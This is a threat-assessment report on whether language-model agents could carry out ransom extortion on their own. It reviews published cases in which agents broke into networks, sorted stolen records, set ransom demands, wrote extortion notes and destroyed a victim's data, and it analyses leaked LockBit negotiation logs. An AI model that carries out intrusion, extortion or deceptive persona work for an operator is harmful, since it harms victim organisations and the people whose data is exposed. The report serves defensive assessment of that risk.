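# Could AI agents run extortion on their own? Assessing the threat from autonomous ransom negotiation

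## Digital extortion, language model agents and the question to be answered

Digital extortion is the crime of demanding money by threatening someone's data or computer systems. Its best-known tool is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, describes how criminals later began to copy files before encrypting them and also threaten to publish them, which is known as double extortion. Some now skip the encryption and demand payment only to keep the stolen data private, which is called data-only extortion.

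Double extortion spread quickly from 2019 because it got organisations to pay, according to TechTarget's *Updated 'StopRansomware Guide' warns of shifting tactics*. A company with good backups can restore its files without paying for the key, but backups don't stop attackers from publishing what they stole. To make that threat credible, most groups run a leak site, where they name victims who have not paid and post their files. *IOCTA 2026*, a cybercrime assessment by the EU police agency Europol, reports that many victims are now more willing to pay to prevent a leak than to recover their data. This matters for any judgement about AI because the force of a threat to publish depends on what the files contain, and somebody has to read them to find out.

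### A divided trade

Few extortionists do the whole job themselves. The most common arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the software and a negotiation site to partners, called affiliates, for a share of the payments. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, stresses that the affiliate, not the service, usually gains and uses the access to the victim. After the attack on Royal Mail, the LockBit service denied responsibility until it worked out which affiliate was behind it.

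The service's share has shrunk as services compete for affiliates. According to the NCSC, it was about 45 per cent until shortly before 2023. Forescout, a security company that analysed a LockBit database leaked in May 2025, found a share of 20 per cent, and Europol's figures for Qilin, a dominant group of 2025, put it at 15 to 20 per cent. Access brokers support this partnership by breaking into networks in bulk and selling the entry, and money launderers by converting the cryptocurrency. Closed groups, such as Cl0p, write their own software and carry out their own attacks.

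The question "could an agent run extortion?" is too broad to answer because different people do different parts of the work. It helps to split the crime into eight stages.

| Stage | What it involves | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Deciding which organisation to pursue | Affiliate, or the broker who selects which access to sell |
| Gaining access | Entering the network, copying files and, with ransomware, encrypting them | Affiliate, sometimes with bought access |
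| Profiling | Finding out who the victim is, what it earns and what the stolen files contain | Affiliate or broker; some services sell help |
| Pricing | Setting the opening demand, the first sum asked for | Affiliate |
| Making contact | Telling the victim of the attack and opening a channel for talks | Affiliate, through the service's software and site |
| Negotiating | Exchanging offers until the sides reach a settlement or break off | Affiliate, or a negotiator from the service |
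| Collecting | Receiving the payment and turning it into spendable money | Affiliate and service, with outside launderers |
| Delivering what was promised | Supplying a working key, or keeping the data private | Affiliate, with the service's tools |

Attackers do not always choose a victim before breaking in. The NCSC says that criminals find most victims by gathering access on a large scale and then filtering it for organisations worth extorting. Forescout seems to disagree. It found in the LockBit data that some affiliates concentrated on one region or industry and often knew exactly whom they were attacking. Both accounts can be true if criminals do much of the choosing after the break-in, because the leaked records begin roughly where the filtering ends. For an assessor, choosing and profiling victims may therefore be a single task of sorting a long list of compromised networks by likely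 value.

In both profiling and pricing, the criminals are aiming for the victim's reservation price, the most it would pay before preferring to refuse. They cannot see this number, but the leak shows them trying to guess it. One LockBit affiliate told a Swiss technology provider that he would look into its finances before naming a sum, then demanded $2 million. Another claimed to have based his demands on the victims' cyber insurance.

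Delivery is the last step, but it affects whether later victims pay. Forescout describes a Chinese manufacturer that paid $6,000, received a decryption tool and found that many of its files stayed locked. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* explains that the large services invest in working decryption tools to avoid this, because their business depends on victims believing that payment will bring their data back. An agent working for someone who could not restore the files would have no reputation for delivery to rely on, however well it negotiated.

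Research on AI and cybercrime has concentrated on gaining access to systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The last tactic, Impact, covers acts such as encrypting files. The catalogue does not include pricing or negotiation, so the ransom appears in such a model only as part of the damage that follows a successful attack. An agent's success at hacking does not show how well it would handle the stages between stealing the data and collecting the ransom.

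### What an agent is, and how much it does alone

A language model by itself produces text in response to text. A language model agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, so it can act, read the result and choose its next step. For example, an agent with access to a folder of a thousand documents can open them and write a summary, rather than just advise the user on how to summarise them.

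Agents differ in how much they do without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They separate it from capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every action. Their five levels run from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

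Three are enough for extortion, and each applies to a single stage:

1. A person does the stage with AI advice.
2. An agent does the stage with human approval.
3. An agent does the stage alone.

Harrow Freight is an invented haulage company with 180 employees. An operator (the person who sets an agent to work and gains from what it does) has copied its payroll and customer contracts and encrypted its dispatch system. The company's lawyer writes that Harrow cannot afford the demand. At level 1, the operator asks a model whether that is plausible, considers the answer and writes the reply himself. At level 2, the agent reads the lawyer's message, checks it against the company's accounts and drafts a reply with a new figure, but sends it only if the operator approves. At level 3, the agent replies on its own in the middle of the night and keeps trading offers until it reaches a settlement, which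 the operator reads about in the morning.

Other stages of the same crime may be at different levels. The operator might have bought access from a broker with no AI involved, let an agent sort the stolen files alone, and collected the money himself. Calling the whole attack "autonomous" or "AI-assisted" would hide these differences, so an assessor should record a level for each stage. Europol describes a similar mixture in fraud, where criminals use voice chatbots to screen potential victims in bulk before human callers take over.

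Level 2 is the hardest to identify from outside. An operator who approves every message without reading it has in effect moved to level 3. One who lets routine messages go out but approves each new figure is still at level 2, because he controls what matters most in a negotiation. A low level does not prove that the agent was incapable of more, since a careful criminal may not trust it with his income.

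### Building the threat model

A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could happen and what might stop it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that threat models for AI misuse in cybercrime cover the feasibility and cost of misuse, the motives and capabilities of the people involved, and concrete scenarios. A threat model for extortion needs five elements: actor, capability, opportunity, harm and countermeasure.

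The actor is a person or group that directs an agent to extort money. A model that blackmails someone on its own initiative is a different problem, with different causes and remedies. Capability is what the actor can do with the agent at each of the eight stages. Opportunity is everything else the actor needs, such as a way into a network, a model that will cooperate and a means of receiving payment. Harm includes the ransom, the interruption of the victim's work and the exposure of people whose records were in the files. The last two can be severe even when nobody pays.

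*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a cyber risk as a path from a hazard (a model with offensive abilities) through an event (an attack) to its consequences. Countermeasures can act upstream, by limiting what the model can do, or downstream, by strengthening defences or containing the damage. Extortion offers one more place to intervene, the victim's decision to pay, because the crime earns nothing without it.

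### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is the extra harm or income that criminals can achieve with AI compared with what they could achieve without it. Criminals already extort successfully, so an agent that only repeats what they do adds little. Murray and colleagues distinguish three forms of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without it. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, and they give no simple formula for it.

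Each of these depends on who is extorting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled gang earns $5 million a year and that agents raise this to $5.5 million by taking over routine correspondence, while a lone novice's income from extortion rises from $1,000 to $41,000. The novice now earns 41 times as much and the gang 1.1 times as much, but the gang gains $500,000 and the novice only $40,000. It would take 250 such novices to add as much as 20 such gangs. The ratio is undefined for someone who would never have tried extortion without AI, because their earlier income from it was zero. An assessment should therefore give the difference in money alongside any ratio, and say how many people it expects in each group.

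The causes differ too. A gang that already has good negotiators may be short of victims able to pay, in which case an agent would save it labour but hardly change its income. A novice may not know what a set of stolen contracts is worth or how to answer a lawyer, and an agent could supply that knowledge. But the novice also needs access to a victim's systems before advice on bargaining is of any use.

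How much an agent helps a novice also depends on what other help he can get. Europol reports that public ransomware services let almost anyone sign up and can include help with negotiation. In August 2025 the group DragonForce announced a service that analyses stolen data and prepares tailored extortion material, for a fee that can exceed 20 per cent of the ransom. For a novice who can hire such help, an agent mostly saves the fee, so the gain for a novice working alone is the upper end of the range.

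No experiment has yet settled whether novices or experts gain more from AI, even for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people at the research institute RAND. On the easiest chain of tasks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants, but the estimates of uplift over whole attack chains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. By contrast, in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, experienced teams gained a good deal from agentic AI and weaker teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The competition was not a randomised trial, so the teams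 may have differed in more than their tools. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between skill and uplift, but most of their estimates came from a language model playing the part of experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The AI's level of autonomy may explain more than the user's skill. In the RAND trial people did the work and the AI advised, which is level 1. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested agents running on newer models on the same challenges. With little guidance, the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person had to step in only when a process hung. The novice's lack of skill still set the limit at level 1 but hardly mattered close to level 3. However, the targets in these tests were passive, with no defender to respond and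 no frightened manager deciding whether to pay, so the result applies much better to gaining access than to negotiating.

Level 3 also changes what limits the number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that this number will depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. In extortion, a person who must write or approve every message can handle only so many victims at once. Without that person, the limits are the supply of compromised networks and the number of victims willing to pay.

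## What AI agents have done in known extortion cases

AI agents have broken into networks, sorted stolen files, worked out what to demand and written ransom notes. None of the cases below shows an agent reaching a settlement with a victim on its own. In the one case where investigators followed a ransom from negotiation to payment, agents had helped the gang inside victims' networks, but the investigators did not report that AI took part in the negotiations.

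That gap partly reflects who investigates these crimes. An AI developer can see what a criminal asks its model to do, but not the emails a victim sends afterwards, unless the criminal pastes them in. A security company that examines an attacked network finds the commands and the ransom note, but rarely sees the attacker's own computer. Because neither is well placed to watch the negotiation, a report that does not mention AI in the talks is only weak evidence that a person handled them.

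### From stolen accounts to a demand

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of an agent working on the extortion itself. A criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal encrypted nothing and threatened to publish data the agent had copied, so this was data-only extortion.

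After the theft, the agent extracted thousands of personal, financial and medical records from the files and organised them so they could be used to make money. It analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, as the LockBit affiliate did by hand when he researched a Swiss company's finances before setting his price. It then wrote ransom notes for display on victims' machines, with details such as exact financial figures and employee numbers. The agent also drafted plans that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or extorting the people whose records were in it. Anthropic does not report that anyone carried out the plans against individuals.

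How much of this the agent did alone is less clear. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions and priorities for choosing targets, but Anthropic says the agent still made both tactical and strategic decisions. A ransom note looks the same whether the agent calculated the figure and the criminal approved it (level 2) or the agent set it alone (level 3). The sample documents in the report can't show which happened, because Anthropic labels them as simulated.

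One passage of Anthropic's report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000, but another includes occasional demands above $500,000. Anthropic also describes the calculated amounts as "optimal", which nobody can check without knowing what the victims paid or would have paid. The report describes no payments, and Entrepreneur, a business magazine, noted that the hacker's takings were not public.

The report also doesn't describe any exchange with a victim. One of the simulated documents includes negotiating advice, but it was prepared before any talks. Each note gave the victim an email address, but it is unknown whether anyone wrote, or whether a person or Claude composed any replies. The evidence therefore doesn't show that GTG-2002 was a case of AI negotiation.

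A ransomware service called GLOBAL GROUP advertised a negotiation chatbot in June 2025. The advertisement suggests that the service expected affiliates to want one, but it does not establish that the chatbot worked or ever replied to a victim. The chatbot's level of autonomy is also unclear, since the word could mean software that suggests replies to an affiliate or software that sends them. An assessor would need a chat log, or an account from a victim or affiliate, before counting this as AI negotiation in use.

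### JADEPUFFER and the missing key

In July 2026 Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported what it considered the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how an agent got into an exposed server and moved from there to its intended target, a separate production database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a demand with a Bitcoin address and an email contact.

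The agent did the technical work competently but handled the extortion badly. It generated an encryption key, displayed it once and did not store or send it, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The ransom note that Clark reproduces does not include a sum. According to a comment in its code, the agent had first copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

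The Bitcoin address is the one that Bitcoin's developer documentation uses as an example, so a model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Either the agent made up the payment details and a stranger would have received the ransom, or the operator supplied his own address, which happens to appear in the documentation. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and leaves both possibilities open.

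The evidence that an agent did the work inside the network is much better. Its commands contained comments explaining the reason for each step, including which databases were likely to bring the highest return. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds later. It also reacted to text someone had planted in the target in a way that makes sense only if it understood the text. Clark counts more than 600 distinct commands in a short period. Together, these observations strongly support level 3 at the access stage.

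The sessions Sysdig recorded don't show who chose the victim. The agent logged in to the database with valid administrator credentials, but Sysdig didn't see how it got them. The operator may have supplied them along with the target, or the agent may have obtained them in a session that Sysdig did not record. An assessor should therefore leave the first stage blank.

News coverage was less cautious. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) presented the attack as one with no human directing it. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objects to this kind of reading. He argues that a person directed the model, and that this person appears unskilled because they let it encrypt a system without making sure that the key survived. He worries that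 people will blame the AI and forget the criminal, who can be held to account.

Walton and Sysdig disagree less than the headlines suggest. Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to an operator who uses an agent, so its own account includes a person, and Walton does not dispute that the agent carried out the steps. But Sysdig's data do not justify his certainty that the operator failed to provide a Bitcoin address. The lost key is consistent with an operator who started the agent and did not check its work before it destroyed the data. In that case, the attack itself would be level 3, although a human decided to start it.

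Sysdig's second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), suggests that someone learned from the mistake. Clark reports that the same operator returned later that month with purpose-built ransomware and the same contact address in its note. This program protects the encryption key so that the holder of a matching private key can recover it, which means the operator could now restore a victim's files. The new note set a seven-day deadline and told victims to write for payment instructions. Clark found no leak site and no sign of data theft.

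The fault that made payment pointless in the first attack was gone within weeks, so the clumsiness of that attack shouldn't be treated as a lasting limit on what such operators can do. Clark thinks the change shows an operator developing reusable tools, which suggests that a person was making decisions between attacks. But the second note still had no price, and any bargaining would have happened in an email inbox that no investigator has seen.

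Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes two other criminals who also struggled to turn access into money. One was a lone hacker who used several models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other was a person in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. After the first JADEPUFFER attack, the security company ZeroFox concluded that autonomous agents were still likely to produce demands that did not work. AI helped the operators in these cases most with gaining access, and none of them appears to have had the negotiation site, reputation or practice of an established ransomware service.

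### Agents working for gangs that get paid

Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, is a ransomware group that has received a ransom payment. One of its affiliates left a folder open on the internet containing his tools, command history and conversations with Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The security company CloudSEK (2026) examined the folder and found that he had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026. A key hidden in his encryption program also gave CloudSEK access to the record of a past negotiation, which began with a demand and a publication deadline and ended in a settlement.

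CloudSEK then traced the payment with TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. They identified two confirmed payments by Aurora victims and two more that probably came from other victims. This is the only case here in which outsiders have both seen the negotiation and traced the payment.

But the AI seems to have worked at a different stage. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings by the security company Sophos, which recovered some of the gang's files from Cursor. The attackers gave agents targets, objectives and stolen logins, and the agents moved through the networks with little further input. People controlled the break-ins and the deployment of the ransomware. The agents gained high-level control of some victims' networks, and three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

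CloudSEK describes the negotiation as one between the operator and a victim, and reports no AI in it. It also withholds the victim's name, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent had worked on that network. The payment shows that the gang could extort successfully, but not whether it earned more than it would have without AI. The agent also did not always achieve its objectives, according to a study by the company Gambit Security cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*.

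About one in five of the affiliate's confirmed victims had been listed on the leak site by the time CloudSEK published. Some of the rest may have paid, since gangs mostly list victims who refuse. Or he may have broken into more networks than he had time to extort. In that case, an agent that gave him more access would have helped little, but one that handled correspondence with victims might have helped a good deal. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

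A criminal's conversations with an AI assistant are direct evidence that the criminal used one, but investigators often have only the traces left on the victim's machines. In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of schools in the UK. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a study for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu tried to work out who or what had typed the attack's commands from their timing.

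When one command failed, the attacker repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one detail 49 seconds later, and switched to a completely different approach 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds whatever the size of the change, while starting a new task took minutes. Bitdefender interprets this as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries. The commands also contained the kind of error a model makes when it writes from memory without consulting the manual.

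This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote some of the commands, but much weaker evidence of autonomy. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, never identified the model and could not rule out that a person was copying text back and forth. Forty seconds is enough time to paste an error message into a chatbot and paste the answer back. The school attack could therefore belong at level 1, 2 or 3. There was stronger evidence of autonomy in the JADEPUFFER attack, where the 31-second fix included a separate attempt after 12 seconds and there were hundreds of self-explaining commands.

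Timing would help even less with a negotiation. Either side may wait hours or days before replying, often on purpose, so replies need not be quick, and a slow one doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it. To show that an agent had negotiated, an investigator would need the operator's records, as in the Aurora case, or the AI developer's.

### What criminals kept for themselves

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on that kind of access for a larger set of cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of them involve extortion. One was the work of GTG-50014, several people whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment to keep it private. The other was the work of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial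 technology companies.

Agents did a large share of the stealing. In one operation by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. When they breached a software provider, they could also reach its customers' data, which gave them more leverage over the provider. GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data.

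Anthropic reports no ransom payment in either case. One of the affiliates claimed that two of the companies he extorted paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through their bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting security flaws. Anthropic mentions no other money received. Both groups also ran some of their attacks on stolen AI access keys, which lowers their costs and makes detection harder.

Anthropic says that across its cyber cases people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money, even where agents ran for hours or days with little supervision. It doesn't describe AI negotiating with a victim in either extortion case. The criminals may have kept this work because they didn't trust agents with decisions that affected their income, or because extortion took only a few hours and automating it would have saved little labour compared with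 automating the break-in. Better models would weaken the first reason, but the second would hold until a criminal had more victims than he could handle.

Anthropic concludes from the same cases that agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the possible payoff largely unchanged, so criminals can pursue victims who were previously not worth the effort. This would increase the number of attacks. An agent that was better at setting ransoms or negotiating could also raise the payoff.

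The report's section on fraud describes a China-based company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The company hired real people for video calls and other things the model could not do. This is evidence that criminals can already use a model to hold very large numbers of conversations, at level 3 and for money. But the section contains no extortion of individuals, and nobody on the apps was bargaining over a price. Buying more messages on a dating app is also a different decision from a company's choice about whether to pay a ransom.

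### AI in the talks themselves

The closest evidence of AI in real ransom negotiations concerns FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that began operating around September 2025. According to Uren, the group breaks in by simple means that don't require AI. After the theft, it uses models to identify what it has stolen and to justify its ransom demand.

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports an example from the security company GuidePoint Security, in which the group FulcrumSec used a language model to search a large collection of stolen databases for people who appeared in more than one. GuidePoint judged that without AI this would have required inside knowledge of the databases or a long period of human work. The group combined the results with negotiation messages in English that a model had written. In GuidePoint's view, this helped the group anchor the talks, which means making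 its own figure the starting point for bargaining.

In June 2026 FulcrumSec told the website DataBreaches.net that it had stolen 700,717 files from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and had opened with a demand for $25 million. It said that a team of AI agents had analysed private AI models among the files, and that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years of development. All of this is FulcrumSec's own account, given during the extortion attempt, when it had an obvious interest in making the data sound valuable and its analysis thorough. The demand is fifty times the top of the $75,000 to $500,000 range Anthropic reported for GTG-2002, but Novo Nordisk is one of Europe's largest companies, so the difference is weak evidence about the AI.

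GuidePoint's other example is DragonForce, the ransomware service that sold affiliates an analysis of the data they had stolen. During negotiations the group claimed to have lawyers on its staff, implying that it understood the victim's legal exposure. GuidePoint believes DragonForce uses language models to make such pressure plausible. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware & Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) describes AI more generally as a productivity tool that groups use to analyse stolen files, personalise negotiations and put psychological pressure on victims.

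These cases extend the use of AI from the break-in to the bargaining, but its level of autonomy is unknown. A model that drafts a message for a criminal to edit is at level 1, and the finished message does not show whether a person or the model decided to send it. GuidePoint describes the group as driving the negotiation with AI-written messages, which suggests that a person was still in charge. Uren says that both groups have sometimes been paid. Neither he nor GuidePoint compares these negotiations with similar ones the groups conducted without AI, so the cases show that criminals find the models useful, but not that victims paid more because of them.

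### How much weight the counts can bear

Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models. These companies have the data, so their commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the reports. But a label such as "AI-driven" can cover anything from an email translated by AI to an agent at level 3, and a company that applies the label broadly gets a more striking headline.

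Sophos provides a rare check on such a count. In its casework for the year to 29 June 2026, staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. When Sophos reviewed each one, it confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34, or 40 per cent. Its analysts also found four cases that had not been tagged. The 34 cases cover all types of attack, so they do not show what share of ransomware attacks use AI. Estimating that share would require a stated definition of AI use, a count of all the ransomware attacks examined and a description of the method used to verify each case.

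Victim counts differ even for a single well-documented criminal. For the Aurora affiliate, CloudSEK counted more than twenty compromised organisations and Gambit Security counted ten victims. OODA Loop, a technology news site, cites a Reuters count of at least seven confirmed breaches. CloudSEK included every organisation he broke into, with or without AI, while Gambit counted those against which he used the Cursor agent. Gambit says he used Cursor from 8 April to 26 May, but CloudSEK places its use in the final weeks of a period that ended in July. Markovic notes that both companies apparently worked from the same exposed folder, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation.

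The cases also lag behind the technology. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and the criminals in its 2026 report used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Public cases cover only criminals who were caught, using the models they could get, so they reveal little about how well the best current models would negotiate.

### The cases stage by stage

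The numbers in the table give the level of autonomy, from 1 (AI only gives advice) to 3 (an agent acts alone). A range means the evidence fits more than one level. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence about who did the work.

| Case | Choosing a victim | Gaining access | Profiling | Pricing | Making contact | Negotiating | Collecting | Delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
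| GLOBAL GROUP | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chatbot advertised, use unproven | Unknown | Unknown |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | 3 | 3, ranking databases only | No sum in the notes | 3 in the first attack | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible in the first attack |
| Aurora affiliate | Person | Person broke in, agent at 2–3 inside | Unknown | Unknown | Person | Settlement reached, no AI reported | Payments traced, no AI reported | Unknown |
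| 3AM school attack | Unknown | 1–3, inferred from behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GTG-50014 | Mostly person | 2–3 | 2–3 | Mostly person | No AI reported | No AI reported | Mostly person | Unknown |
| GTG-50020 | Mostly person | 2–3 | Unknown | Mostly person | No AI reported | No AI reported | Mostly person | Unknown |
| FulcrumSec | Unknown | Person | 1–3 | AI analysis used to justify the sum | Unknown | 1–3, messages written by AI | Sometimes paid, AI role unknown | Unknown |

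## What leaked negotiation logs show

Leaked records show the work that an AI agent would take over from human ransom negotiators. Most of the correspondence is routine, and the volume is surprisingly low. LockBit's affiliates and victims exchanged about 34 messages a day across the whole service. The harder tasks, such as working out what a victim can afford or fixing a decryption tool that fails, take up few messages but can determine how much the criminals earn.

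### Where the logs come from

The most complete record comes from LockBit. On 7 May 2025 someone hacked the panel its affiliates used to manage attacks and talk to victims, defaced the homepage and posted a link to a copy of the database. The hacker claimed to be from Prague, according to Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*. The data cover 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. Forescout counted 4,423 messages in 208 conversations with 132 victims.

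Ransomchats is a public collection of negotiations with many ransomware groups. Valéry Marchive, a French journalist who co-founded the technology site LeMagIT, built it over several years. By the time of his talk *What breadcrumbs get left in negotiations?* (2023), he had gathered more than 150 negotiations. He and Julien Mousqueton now supply the transcripts to the tracking website Ransomware.live, whose *Negotiation Analytics* counts 278 negotiations with 29 groups. Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues, in *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues* (2026), say the transcripts come from criminals' leak sites and from disclosures by people who help victims respond to attacks.

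The largest set of negotiation logs is private. In 2021 Hack and Wu, two analysts at the security company Fox-IT, studied 681 negotiations involving one type of ransomware, collected in 2019, and 30 involving another, collected in late 2020 and early 2021. To protect their sources, they do not disclose how they got the transcripts, so outsiders cannot check which negotiations are missing.

Two further leaks contain conversations among the criminals. On 25 February 2022 the Conti group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and two days later someone began to publish its internal messages. KELA's *ContiLeaks* (2022) describes the leaker as a suspected Ukrainian researcher. *Conti Inc* (Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia, 2023) analyses a version with 168,711 messages involving 346 people. About ten weeks of messages are missing, and *Conti Inc* suggests that the leaker may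 have removed them on purpose.

Black Basta's internal chats leaked on 11 February 2025 and cover about a year from September 2023. SpyCloud's *Exposed Credentials & Ransomware Operations* puts them at about 200,000 messages. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* reports that the leaker, known as ExploitWhispers, claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks. The security company Trellix found no evidence of such attacks in the chats. Trellix also regards Black Basta as a new name for Conti, so the Conti and Black Basta leaks may describe the habits of a single organisation.

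### How many of LockBit's victims paid

Forescout found 19 ransom payments in the LockBit data. Between 9 and 22 per cent of victims paid, depending on who counts as a victim.

| What is counted | Number | Share with a payment |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 208 | 9% |
| Distinct victims | 132 | 14% |
| Victims whose chat went beyond the automated first message | 116 | 16% |
| Victims with meaningful chats | 88 | 22% |

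The lowest rate counts some victims more than once, because their negotiations ran over several conversations. The highest rate leaves out victims who hardly responded, so it is the best guide to how talks end once they are under way, although it depends on Forescout's judgement of which chats were meaningful. None of the four rates measures the share of attacked organisations that paid. Affiliates prepared ransomware for about 550 targets, but they may not have used it against all of them.

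The same difficulty affects Hack and Wu's figures. In their first dataset, 116 of 681 victims paid (17 per cent). In their second, they report that 15 of 105 victims paid (14 per cent), but they also describe that dataset as 30 negotiations. If all 15 payments came from those negotiations, the payment rate among negotiations was 50 per cent. The other 75 victims may never have negotiated, but Hack and Wu do not explain the difference.

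The number of LockBit payments is also uncertain. Techzine reports that another security company, Defenced, found 18. Castaño and colleagues found 19 Bitcoin addresses in the chats that had received money and 19 addresses in the database that had received LockBit's commission, but they could link only 16 of the payments to a commission. If the unmatched addresses all represent separate ransoms, there were 22. This total excludes any payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace, and any arranged off the platform. Forescout saw two cases in which affiliates and victims apparently moved their talks elsewhere, which would have let the affiliates avoid the commission.

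Most of the known ransoms were small. LockBit received about $76,000 in commission from 18 of the 19 payments in Forescout's count. At its 20 per cent share, this implies total ransoms of about $380,000, an average of about $21,000. Defenced counted a similar total of just over $348,000, and the largest payment was about $60,000.

Forescout reports that the Swiss technology provider mentioned earlier made the remaining payment of about $2 million, which would be more than five times as much as all the others combined. The chat does not show this ransom being paid. Forescout inferred it from a transfer of 4.22 bitcoin to LockBit, which it interpreted as a 20 per cent commission and linked to an affiliate who had demanded $2 million. The wallet that sent the transfer had held about 22.4 bitcoin, and a fifth of that is nearly 4.5, so Forescout has to assume that LockBit slightly reduced the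 affiliate's commission.

The dates are a bigger problem. Forescout places the first contact on 19 May and the demand on 24 May, but the leaked data end on 29 April and the hack took place on 7 May. Either the dates are wrong or the conversation came from another source. Castaño and colleagues linked 16 commissions to payment addresses in the chats, but these total only 0.67 bitcoin, so the 4.22 bitcoin commission must be one of the three they could not link. LockBit did receive a large transfer, but the $2 million ransom remains an inference. An assessor estimating what a typical affiliate earns should give the result with and without that ransom.

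### A mostly routine exchange

Some of the correspondence was automated before AI was involved. LockBit's platform sent each victim the first message, and for 16 of the 132 victims, that was the only message in the chat.

To find out what happened next, Castaño and colleagues took the attackers' messages from 51 chats and used software to group those with similar meanings. This gave 24 groups. A language model suggested a label for each, and the researchers checked the labels and discarded four groups that were mixed or trivial, such as one-word agreements. The largest of the remaining groups covered:

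- introductions and demands
- free tests to prove that decryption works
- haggling over the price
- warnings about losing or publishing data
- requests for payment
- instructions for recovering files.

The researchers then looked at the order of the messages. They counted a new exchange after any gap of more than three hours, which gave 148 exchanges, and calculated how often one kind of message followed another. They kept only the most probable 15 per cent of these transitions, which left a playbook of nine themes. They describe a typical progression from automated requests to explicit threats.

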